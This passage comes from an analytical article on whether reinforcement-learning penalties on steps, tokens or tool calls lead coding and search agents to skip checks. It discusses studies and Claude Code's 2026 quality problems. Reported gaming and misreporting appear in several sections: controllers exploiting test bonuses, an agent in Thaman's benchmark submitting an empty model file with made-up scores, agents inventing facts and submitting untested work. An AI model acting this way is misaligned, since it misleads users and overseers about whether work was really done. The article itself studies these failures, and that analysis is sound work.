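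A uniform penalty per token also takes no account of which tokens matter, so a model reduces it as much by dropping an intermediate result as by dropping a filler word. In another test, Xie and colleagues replaced pieces of a four-billion-parameter model's reasoning with compact internal representations. When they chose the pieces at random, accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left every number in place, it fell only to 51.8%. Some of that difference comes from compressing less, since keeping the numbers left about 80% of the original length, compared with about 30% for random replacement.

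Models can shorten their reasoning without losing accuracy if they can replace some of the text with another form. In a further experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues set it up so that at each step it could either write a token or produce a vector (a list of numbers fed back into the model) that stood for two or three tokens. The reward subtracted a penalty proportional to the share of reasoning left as text, with a strength that adjusted automatically and settled near 0.9. The model averaged 63.9% on the four benchmarks with reasoning 11.9 positions long, compared with 63.7% and 24.3 positions when rewarded only for accuracy. However, people can't read these vectors, so they would have no simple way to count the remaining checks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes intermediate reasoning less visible.

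### Fewer searches under OTC-PO

A penalty on search calls affects how much outside information an agent gathers. OTC-PO, the method that multiplies correctness by tool efficiency, cut searches by 23% to 68% in its main tests. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared it with Search-R1, which trains search agents by rewarding only the final answer. They used models with three and seven billion parameters and trained them with GRPO, which estimates advantages by comparing a group of rollouts, and PPO, which estimates them with a separate model.

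The agents answered questions from Natural Questions, where most questions are about a single fact, and HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one article. Each cell in the table gives the Search-R1 result first and the OTC-PO result second.

| Model and method | Natural Questions: searches | Natural Questions: accuracy | HotpotQA: searches | HotpotQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
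| 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.72 → 1.03 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.80 → 1.39 | 31.2% → 36.5% |
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |

The larger model trained with PPO made less than a third as many searches on Natural Questions and was almost as accurate, so most of the searches it dropped were probably unnecessary. The smaller model lost 4.8 points on the same benchmark, but its expected reward still rose slightly, from about 0.300 to 0.307, assuming every question used the average number of searches. As with the word problems, training increased the smaller model's reward while making its answers worse.

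The gains under GRPO are harder to interpret. Wang, Qian and colleagues report that GRPO training was less stable and that their reward delayed the collapse of training, so the agents without a penalty may have been unusually weak. The agents trained with OTC-PO also had a different prompt, which told them to "make every search call count", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompt.

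Most of the averages in the table are close to one search, which the reward formula may explain. A second search lowers the reward for a correct answer from 0.87 to 0.71, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 22% of its current value. A search that finds a new fact can easily do that, but a search that confirms a fact the agent has already found usually can't.

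On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two benchmarks of questions that need several facts, the smaller model trained with PPO averaged 1.05 searches, down from 1.92 and 1.68. Its accuracy fell from 5.1% to 4.5% on MuSiQue and from 25.8% to 23.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The larger model still made about 1.9 searches on both, and its accuracy rose. The smaller model seems to have learned to search once regardless of the question, whereas the larger one searched more when the question required it.

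### Would these tests reveal a lost check?

By the break-even formula, skipping a check lowers accuracy by p·d·r, the chance that the answer is wrong, the check reveals the error and the agent corrects it. If all three happen on one question in 100, accuracy falls by one percentage point, which is easy to miss when two separately trained models already differ by that much.

A small change in average accuracy can hide larger gains and losses on individual questions. On Natural Questions, the larger model trained with Wang, Qian and colleagues' PPO method answered 6.45% of questions correctly that Search-R1 got wrong, and failed on 6.92% that Search-R1 got right. It lost about 15% of Search-R1's correct answers, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Two models trained the same way would also disagree on some questions, and a second Search-R1 run would show how much disagreement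 to expect. Inspecting the lost questions would show whether Search-R1 had corrected an error with a second search.

The tests with a code interpreter are smaller still, using 30 AIME problems from each of two years. On the 2024 set, the larger model went from 2.1 code runs per problem to 0.7, and its accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On the 2025 set, its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%. The model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both sets. Each drop is a single problem, so the results can't show whether skipping calculations causes a modest loss in accuracy.

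Wang, Qian and colleagues also score agents by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. This measure can improve while an agent becomes less reliable. Productivity rose by 51.3% for the smaller model that lost 4.8 points. An agent that halves its tool calls and loses a quarter of its correct answers would score 50% higher.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many answers have evidence behind them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the larger model trained with OTC-PO and GRPO averaged 0.43 searches per question, so it answered at least 57% of the questions without searching. It was slightly more accurate than Search-R1 (59.7% versus 57.8%). Relying on memory is often sensible for trivia with fixed answers. These tests don't measure the risks of relying on it for a current price or a recent change in the law, where the model's memory may be out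 of date and the user would have no source to check.

### Agents that skip searches without a penalty

Search agents make some of the same mistakes when searches carry no penalty. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents with three and seven billion parameters using a reward only for the final answer, and evaluated them on seven benchmarks. The smaller agent made at least one of three mistakes in 23.4% of its attempts: answering without searching, repeating a query, or sending a malformed or empty query.

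| Agent | Attempts | Retrieved text contained the answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | With at least one fault | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| 3B | Without these faults | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| 7B | With at least one fault | 37.4% | 17.4% |
| 7B | Without these faults | 67.9% | 56.9% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping a search, because the group with faults includes agents that searched too much or made formatting errors as well as agents that never searched. An agent that doesn't search can't retrieve the answer, so part of the gap in retrieval follows from the definition. Harder questions may also cause both repeated queries and wrong answers.

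The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. For the smaller agent, averaging the two groups' retrieval rates, weighted by group size, gives the reported overall rate of 59.5%. The same calculation for correct answers gives 44.5%, but Wang, Wei and colleagues report 36.0% overall. The exact size of the accuracy gap is therefore uncertain.

Comparing whole systems avoids some of these problems. In results that Wang, Wei and colleagues take from the Search-R1 paper, seven-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning to answer without searching averaged about 27% on the seven benchmarks, while Search-R1 averaged 39.6%. For three-billion-parameter models, the averages were about 23% and 33.6%. These comparisons show that access to search helps on average, but not how often an agent skips a search it needed.

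Only 33.3% of the smaller agent's failures to find the answer, and 19.6% of the larger agent's, involved any of the three faults. In the rest, the agent sent valid, distinct queries and still didn't retrieve what it needed. A developer who only counts searches would miss this problem.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tried to improve searching by training agents in two stages. The first stage gave a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contained the correct answer, regardless of what the agent then answered, and the second rewarded only the final answer. For the smaller agent, the share of attempts with a fault fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 40.3%. When the first stage ran longer than about 50 steps, retrieval kept improving but the accuracy of the final answers dropped sharply.

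Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested a small penalty for waste, deducting 0.2 from a rollout's reward in the first stage if it contained a fault such as a repeated or invalid query. After both stages, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 34.7% with the penalty and 36.3% without it. They suggest that the penalty made the agent's behaviour more stable but limited its ability to find evidence. This may be because any extra query could turn out to be repeated or malformed, so an agent can avoid the penalty by searching less. The drop in accuracy is small and comes from one comparison, but it occurred even though the penalty applied only to queries that were useless by definition.

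## Whether coding agents stop reading files and running tests

A developer could settle the question for coding agents by training the same model twice on the same tasks, once with a penalty on steps, tokens or tool calls and once without. They would then count how often each agent reads a file before editing it, how often it runs a test after its last edit, and how often it claims success without having checked. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, though some companies may have run one privately. The experiment would need no new technology, because training systems already record every tool call.

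The most direct evidence comes from two studies discussed earlier, but each has only part of the design needed to show whether penalties make coding agents skip these checks. Ruan and colleagues trained with and without their penalties but judged the results by success rate, and *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* counted test runs but did not establish why they fell.

### A penalty that ended in one-step rollouts

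*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that adjusts an agent's training setup while the agent trains. One of its test cases was a small coding agent whose rollouts had become much longer. The agent's validation score was still rising, but the system was filtering out more and more degenerate rollouts. The system then tried three different rewards. Two of them multiplied the reward for correctness by

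1 − 0.3 × (steps used / steps allowed)

so that a correct rollout that used every allowed step kept 70% of its reward. In one of these runs, the average number of steps fell at first, as intended, and then collapsed until the agent was finishing almost every rollout in a single step. The other run also converged on one step. The third reward left out the step factor, and that agent trained for hundreds of updates without collapsing in this way.

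An agent that takes only one step cannot read a file or run a test and then act on the result. Its checks must therefore have almost disappeared, although *EvoTrainer* counted steps rather than checks. But the agent had also stopped doing the work, so a developer would notice such a collapse within hours. An agent that still repairs most bugs but skips its last test could go unnoticed for much longer.

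The penalty was not large. If the limit were 100 steps, a five-step test would lower the reward for a correct repair by 0.015, so the test in the Django example, worth 0.04, would still be worth running. The break-even formula alone would therefore not have predicted the collapse. Group normalization could plausibly explain it, if the system used it. One of the two rewards rose in stages with partial progress, and when every rollout in a group reaches the same stage, their rewards differ only because of the number of steps. Once every rollout is a failed one-step attempt with a reward of 0, the rewards no longer differ, and the agent gets no signal that would help it recover. *EvoTrainer* reports something consistent with this: nearly all groups had stopped providing a training signal by the end.

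### A student project that counted tests

A 2026 student project from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning comes closer to the missing experiment, on a very small scale. The two students froze a coding model with seven billion parameters and trained a separate network, with about 7,000 parameters, to choose the model's next action. The eight options included two kinds of edit, writing a new test, running the tests, asking the model to criticise its own code, and submitting. The network had at most 20 steps to repair a short faulty Python program.

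The students compared three rewards. The first gave 1 for submitting code that passed the visible tests and 0 otherwise. The second also subtracted 0.01 for each test run and 0.04 for every 1,000 tokens at the end of the attempt. The third added bonuses for good practice to the first reward, such as 0.02 for running the tests after an edit and 0.10 for writing a new test that exposed a bug, and subtracted 0.05 for submitting without testing. They trained five controllers with each reward.

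| Reward | Steps per attempt | Share of steps that ran tests | Share of steps that submitted | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 6.4 | 8–9% | 15% | 73.6% |
| Success minus costs | 5.2 | 8% | 19% | 78.2% |
| Success plus bonuses | 14.5 | 31% | 4% | 0% |

The top two rows differ only in the cost penalty. Multiplying steps by the share of steps that ran tests gives somewhat more than 0.5 test runs per attempt without the penalty and about 0.4 with it. Testing fell a little, but calls to the language model also fell by 29%, so the penalty seems to have shortened attempts generally rather than reducing testing in particular. The share of problems solved didn't fall and may have risen, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the held-out set has only 29 problems.

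This is weak evidence that penalties are safe for checks, because the controllers had hardly learned anything. After training, their choices were still about 93% to 95% as varied as those of a controller picking actions at random. The checks also contributed little to success, so a penalty could reduce testing without visibly lowering the success rate. The frozen model solved 79.3% of the problems when the students asked it once for a solution, more than the controllers averaged under any of the three rewards.

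The students had expected the bonuses to produce disciplined checking. Four of the five controllers with bonuses solved 80% to 90% of a smaller set of problems early in training, but then fell to zero and stayed there. The fifth never solved any. By the end, the controllers ran tests more than four times per attempt and rarely submitted, apparently because submitting would have ended the bonuses. This happened even though the students had already limited the bonus to the first test run after each edit, which kept the controllers from collecting it by rerunning tests on unchanged code.

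The bonuses appear to have another loophole. A controller earns 0.05 for each failing test that starts to pass and loses nothing when a passing test starts to fail. A controller that breaks ten tests and repairs them would earn 0.50, and could then repeat this. The students don't report whether their controllers did so, and they never removed the bonuses one at a time to find which was responsible. They also don't claim that such bonuses always fail. Still, a developer who rewards checks directly because they worry about agents skipping them should expect some agents to collect the rewards without finishing the job.

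### Fewer steps and better tests

An agent can learn to take fewer steps while solving more tasks, so a fall in the number of steps is not a reliable warning sign. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model was then tested on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 new features for existing software (unrelated to the earlier agent of the same name). The median number of steps fell from 150 to 98, while the success rate rose from 26.5% to 43.4%, or from 31.0% if the baseline is the original model's public score. On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the median fell from 102 steps to 78, and the number of tasks solved rose from one to eight.

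The reward didn't penalize steps, tokens or tool calls. For a change to existing code, it was the share of requested features that passed hidden tests, and it dropped to 0 if the agent broke anything that had worked before. The update left out rollouts that hit a length limit, so the agent wasn't penalized for those either. However, the training method may have slightly favored shorter rollouts, because it divides each rollout's effect by its length and so reinforces each token in a short success more strongly than each token in a long one. Mehta and colleagues don't test whether this contributed to the shorter rollouts.

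The effect on checks is harder to establish. Mehta and colleagues paired attempts by the original and trained models at the same task, and read the commands, tests and reasoning in both. They conclude that both models test often but choose different things to test. One task required default values to work in both anonymous and named function definitions. The original model chose a solution that handled only the anonymous form, and tested only that form. The trained model started from the named example in the specification, then tried several variants that could have shown that its interpretation was wrong.

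In the break-even formula, the two models differed in d, the chance that a check reveals an error. For the error that mattered, the original model's tests had a d close to zero, however many it ran. In another case, the task was to write a physics program that worked in two dimensions. The original model assumed one dimension was enough and checked its program against reference data built on the same assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. The trained model worked backwards from a known exact two-dimensional solution, which exposed an instability before it submitted. For a decompression tool with nothing to compare against, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could check the tool's output against the original data.

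A training penalty would lower the agent's reward for the compressor because it took extra steps. The compressor wasn't part of the task, and a developer looking only at the final program might call it wasted effort.

These cases are weak evidence about checking in general, because Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, where one would expect the trained model to check well. They don't describe tasks where the reverse happened or report how often either model ran tests or read files. Fewer steps and better-chosen tests did occur together in the attempts they read, but it is unknown whether the trained model ran more or fewer tests across all 113 tasks.

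The result shows that you can learn little about checks from a falling step count unless you look at what the missing steps contained, and that a developer can get shorter rollouts without penalizing steps. The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested features, so one more useful check would often have been worthwhile.

Counting how often coding agents read files and run tests would not be difficult. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares investigation, editing and verification across all recorded attempts by its coding agents. It adds a reward for behaviour to the usual reward for passing tests, and reports a pattern consistent with stronger verification, along with a rise in success from 32.1% to 34.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The same counts from two training runs, one with a penalty on steps, tokens or tool calls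 and one without, would show whether the penalty leads agents to read fewer files and run fewer tests.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The most detailed public figures on an agent that stopped reading files before editing them come from a deployed product. They concern a reduction in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, and nobody has linked them to a penalty in training. We can still use them to examine whether an agent that reasons less also checks less.

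In early 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become careless. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The statistics behind the complaint also appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). They cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from one user's work on four projects. Claude wrote the analysis from that user's logs.

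The agent read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The document calls this a shift from research-first to edit-first work. In one example of the damage, the agent inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it, because it hadn't seen where the comment ended.

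Penalty experiments lack counts like these, but the comparison has several problems. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, so the baseline figure of 6.6 rests on far less data. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in March, across more projects. About a quarter of the March requests came from helper agents that other agents had started. If a helper read a file and the main agent edited it, the edit might wrongly look unprepared. The usage figures are also hard to reconcile, because the document counts 1,498 requests to the model in the whole of February, but its percentages imply some 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks up to 12 February.

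The user wrote a script to catch the agent when it tried to stop early or blamed someone else for a failure. The script caught it 173 times after 8 March and never before, which TechRadar reported as a rise from zero to around 10 incidents per day. The comparison is probably misleading, because the user wrote the script in response to those incidents and added each phrase it searched for after seeing the agent use it. The script was therefore bound to match the later period better than the earlier one.

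The document's suspected cause was a setting Anthropic had introduced, with the date 12 February in its name, that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny on the discussion site Hacker News, replied that the setting only hid the reasoning and did not change how much the model reasoned. He pointed to two other changes. On 9 February, with the release of the model Opus 4.6, Claude Code had begun to let the model decide how long to think. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium.

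Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three faults. The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic introduced on 4 March because long thinking could make the program appear frozen, and reversed on 7 April. The second was a bug in a change meant to save money on sessions that had been idle for an hour. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it deleted the reasoning again at every turn, so the agent continued without a record of why it had taken its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. The third was an instruction to write less, which was in place from 16 to 20 April.

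Setting these dates beside the weekly figures shows how little of the decline the three faults can explain.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 begins to choose its own thinking time |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered to medium |
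| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug begins to delete earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The ratio dropped by two thirds between the first two weeks, before any of the changes in the table, though those weeks probably contained few edits. It then almost halved after Opus 4.6 arrived. That drop fits the theory that a model reads less when it chooses its own thinking time, but the model itself changed on the same day. The lower effort setting may explain the last part of the decline, from around 3 files read per edit to around 2. However, the person who produced the report objected in the same discussion that the problem persisted with effort at its maximum and automatic thinking time switched off.

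Cherny, posting as bcherny, reported more direct evidence of unchecked claims from five transcripts that a user had sent in, all with effort set to high. The agent had invented a version number for a payment service, part of an identifier for a code change, and a list of software packages. He said it had produced no reasoning in those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. An agent could normally look up all of these facts. Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how often this happens, and turns without reasoning may be correct most of the time. But they do suggest how a token penalty could reduce checking even if tool calls were not penalized, since an agent has to think of a check before running it and the penalty discourages reasoning.

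Counting phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" can be a misleading way to measure how much an agent checks. In the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues trained, a fall in such phrases looked like a loss of checking. In the 6,852 sessions, however, they rose from 8.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls while the agent was reading less, perhaps because an agent that hasn't read the code has more to correct afterwards. Counting file reads and test runs avoids this ambiguity.

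The instruction to write less is the closest of Anthropic's three faults to a token penalty. It set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. Its engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests only after the complaints. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and its successor. The limit applied to what the model wrote, not to how many files it could open, so the drop may have come from less explicit planning between actions. Anthropic doesn't say which behaviour changed, or whether the agent checked less.

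Anthropic's own tests of the lower effort setting had found only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. But users noticed the change soon after Anthropic introduced it, and Fortune (2026) reported complaints about inappropriate shortcuts and mistakes in complex work. If ordinary evaluations can miss a change that users complain about within days, they can probably also miss it when a penalty teaches an agent to skip a check.

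### Agents that skip checks anyway

The remaining evidence doesn't compare step, token or tool-call penalties, but it helps show how often developers should expect agents to skip checks without them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes a deduction of 0.1 for agents that quit after too few tool calls. The models' developers tuned it to stop agents from giving up before they had verified a solution. They didn't penalize steps in general, so something else must have led agents to quit early.

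An agent can fail to learn a check that is central to its task. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains an agent to judge whether a program is correct, and lets it run the program to find out. In the training data, 85% of the programs were faulty, so an agent could be right 85% of the time by always answering "faulty" without running anything. Testing could improve its score by at most 15 percentage points. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, reward rose while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. *Beyond the Verdict* warns that an agent trained this way can give the majority answer and never test. Attempts that ran out of tokens also earned 0, so testing carried some risk.

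*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured shortcuts more systematically, in thirteen models from four companies. The models did tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program, and could cheat in several ways. Thaman recorded cheating in 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning.

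Thaman counts skipping a required check only as part of a broader category, sequence manipulation, which also includes forging a marker to show that a stage is complete, inventing intermediate files, and writing a final report without doing the work it describes. This category makes up 31% of the cheating. Since agents cheated in 6.5% of runs, that amounts to about 2% of runs, and skipped checks are an unknown share of those.

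The recorded example is closer to fabrication than to carelessness. An agent had to train a statistical model and report its performance. It read the script that would check its submission, noticed that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up scores. In its reasoning, it cited time constraints. Each task had a 15-minute limit but no penalty for individual steps. Thaman doesn't examine whether any of the thirteen models had been trained with a penalty on steps, tokens or tool calls, so the results can't link the cheating to such a penalty.

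In Thaman's comparison of easier and harder versions of the tasks, all thirteen models cheated more on the harder ones, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.2%. We would expect this if agents respond to the effort that honest work takes, even when that effort isn't explicitly penalized. However, the harder versions also had tighter limits and more hidden tests, so effort wasn't the only thing that changed.

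The other comparison is by task length. Cheating increased sharply when agents had to complete five stages in a row. Thaman notes that the fifth stage is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. On this account, agents cheat more when they can't verify their work. The evidence is thin because each of the thirteen models attempted only five tasks of that length, so the reported average of 8.1% corresponds to about five cases of cheating in 65 attempts.

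An agent that runs its tests may still fail to act on the results or choose the tests poorly, so a count of test runs can make it look more careful than it was. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take many hours, includes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to write a compiler. Near the end of its budget, the agent saw that 778 of 780 visible tests passed, submitted the compiler as final without fixing the two failures, and scored zero. In another attempt, an agent's own test program reported 34,212 passes and no failures. The agent submitted with full confidence, but its tests had accepted cases that the official tests required the software to reject.

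## Charging only when the effort was unnecessary

A penalty that applies to every rollout discourages useful checks along with wasted effort. Several methods therefore apply it only when the rollout succeeded, when the agent has mastered the task, or when the agent could have succeeded without the action. Most of the experiments used search agents or mathematical reasoning, and nearly all measured accuracy, length or tool calls rather than checks.

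### When the rollout succeeded

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter search agent whose reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The first was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. The second rewarded grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

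Every reward term counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could raise its reward without answering better. At step 500, it got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its reward had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302, as responses hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit and training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit wasn't the cause.

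Verma explains that the agent learned to look diligent, partly by searching a lot. The training log doesn't quite fit this, because at step 1,000 the agent was making only about one query per question and its grounding score was about 88%. It may have learned to search once and copy words from the results, which would satisfy the grounding term and keep the penalties low. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Early in the project, Verma compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, so each dataset's score had a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

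The replacement multiplies the four secondary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + g × (grounding − penalties), with g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore earns no grounding reward and incurs no search penalty. Verma prefers this curve to an all-or-nothing gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, since this kind of training never differentiates the reward. The better reason is that a partly right answer still gets some credit for good searching.

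In a later comparison, an agent trained on the ungated sum didn't collapse but did worse than the gated one. Verma concludes that gating improves what the agent learns rather than preventing collapse. These results support gating in general, but they don't show what the cost penalty did. An agent trained on F1 alone made far too many tool calls and collapsed, but that run removed all four secondary terms at once. The run that removed only the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, too early to show anything. The gated agent's accuracy is also unsettled, because the same model scored 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset.

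Gating the penalty on success does little to protect a check on a task that the agent usually gets right, because a correct answer is still penalized for its searches. In the earlier example, a five-step test raises the chance of a successful repair from 0.90 to 0.94, at a penalty of 0.01 per step. If only successful rollouts are penalized, the expected reward is 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893 with the test and 0.90 without it, so the agent still does better by skipping the test. Verma's gate reduces the test's penalty in a successful rollout from 0.05 to 0.037, which raises the expected reward with the test to 0.906, slightly more than the agent gets by skipping it. But a developer could get the same result by reducing the penalty by 27%.

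Gating on success helps most on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail and so incur no penalty. It removes the incentive to give up early to save steps, but it also does nothing to discourage loops in failed rollouts. If almost every answer is wrong, the secondary reward terms rarely apply and the agent learns almost nothing from them. For such tasks, Verma recommends training on examples or giving partial credit before adding a gate.

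### When the agent has mastered the task

Success in one rollout may be luck, so some methods wait for evidence that the agent succeeds reliably. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, first tried a length penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles. Answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Their alternative, a "lazy" length penalty, has three conditions. It applies only to correct answers, only to those that exceed the shortest correct answer by more than a tolerance, and only while accuracy is close to its best so far. An answer that meets the first and third conditions receives

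- 0.5, if it is within the tolerance
- 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest), if it is longer

where the shortest and longest lengths come from the correct answers to the same question. On the logic puzzles, the tolerance was 200 tokens and accuracy had to be within five percentage points of its peak.

Accuracy on the puzzles was 93%, compared with 79% after training without a length penalty, and the average response during training was 40% shorter. In three mathematical settings, responses were 11% to 33% shorter and average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. Yuan and colleagues measured length and accuracy but not checks, so their results don't show whether the shorter responses contain fewer of them.

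The tolerance protects small checks completely, but the reward drops sharply just beyond it. The longest correct answer loses nothing if it is 200 tokens longer than the shortest, but at 201 tokens it loses a full point, which is the entire reward for success in the Django example. The 1,500-token test would fall far outside this limit, although a developer who knew how long checks usually take could widen the tolerance. The accuracy condition detects only a recent fall in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy has never exceeded 5% always satisfies it.

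*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, penalizing long responses to a problem only if all eight rollouts solve it. Responses up to the median length incur no penalty. Above the median, the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest response, which therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer.

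In the earlier Django group, six rollouts ran tests and took 30 steps, and two skipped them and took 25. If the rule counted steps, the median and the maximum would both be 30, and testing would not be penalized. But if four rollouts skipped the tests, the median would fall to 27.5 and the four that ran them would lose their whole reward. The rule doesn't penalize a check while most rollouts include it, but penalizes it heavily once half of them skip it. Real lengths vary more than this, so some of the rollouts that ran tests would be penalized before half the group skipped them.

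Eight successes in a row are also only modest evidence of mastery. An agent that fails one time in ten passes this test 43% of the time. A developer would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues found that training with this penalty for too long always ended in collapse, with the model giving wrong answers immediately, without reasoning. They suggest that it learned to fail on purpose to avoid the penalty. The formula doesn't support this explanation, because a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, and a single failure cancels the penalty for the rest of its group. More likely, the habit of brevity spread from mastered problems to the others. The collapse came sooner when mastered problems made up more of each batch, which is consistent with this.

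The remedy is to stop training for shorter answers as soon as accuracy starts a sustained decline, then train for accuracy alone. In the main experiment, accuracy fell by 0.3 points when answers were 18.8% shorter and by 2.7 points when they were 37.5% shorter. Training for accuracy then reverses much of the shortening. One model's answers became 21% shorter, then settled at 10% shorter than the originals, and at 3% shorter after a second cycle. Its accuracy ended more than a point higher than it started. Some of the removed reasoning may therefore have been useful, although training for accuracy tends to lengthen answers anyway.

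The same method had a much larger effect on a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the average attempt fell from 96 rounds to 46 and from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, while the success rate fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. The penalty applied only to response length, not to rounds or tool calls. The loss of nine tasks out of 500 may be partly noise, and much of what the agent cut was probably waste. But Li and colleagues didn't report how many of the 50 lost rounds were spent reading files or running tests. The agent could have skipped many checks with only this small a fall in success if those checks seldom found anything.

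Another of their experiments raises a problem for any mastery condition. They trained a related model to be brief on mathematics, code and logic tasks without tools, then tested it as a coding agent. It took 96 rounds per repair instead of 110, and its success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. The mastery test had never covered these repairs, and the model applied the brevity it had learned on problems it could solve reliably to ones it couldn't.

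### When reflection is excessive

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, target second thoughts directly. Their method, ARLCP, counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" and gives a correct answer

R = 1 − a × f(reflection words) − (0.2 − a) × f(length)

The function f compares the answer with other correct answers to the same question and returns a number between 0 and 1. The weight a is meant to reflect the problem's complexity. It is 0.05 for up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 above that. A wrong answer scores 0, so every correct answer scores at least 0.8 higher than any wrong one.

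This measure of complexity is based on the response being scored, not the problem, so two answers to the same question can get different complexity levels. The one with more second thoughts gets the heavier reflection penalty. Yu and colleagues say the scale allows more reasoning on complex problems, but the weight on reflection triples as complexity rises, which is the opposite of how the mastery methods work.

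On competition problems, wrong answers contained more reflection words than correct ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose. This gives some grounds for discouraging reflection, but it doesn't show that reflection caused the errors, because hard problems produce both.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters still gained 5.8 points of accuracy on average across five mathematics benchmarks, with answers 53% shorter, and one with seven billion gained 2.7 points with answers 35% shorter. Scaling the penalty contributed little to the smaller model's accuracy, which rose by 5.5 points with fixed weights of 0.1 each. Yu and colleagues found far fewer reflection words, such as "wait", after training. These words are only a rough measure of checking, but an agent that stops writing them may also stop checking whether its edits worked.

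### When the agent could have done without it

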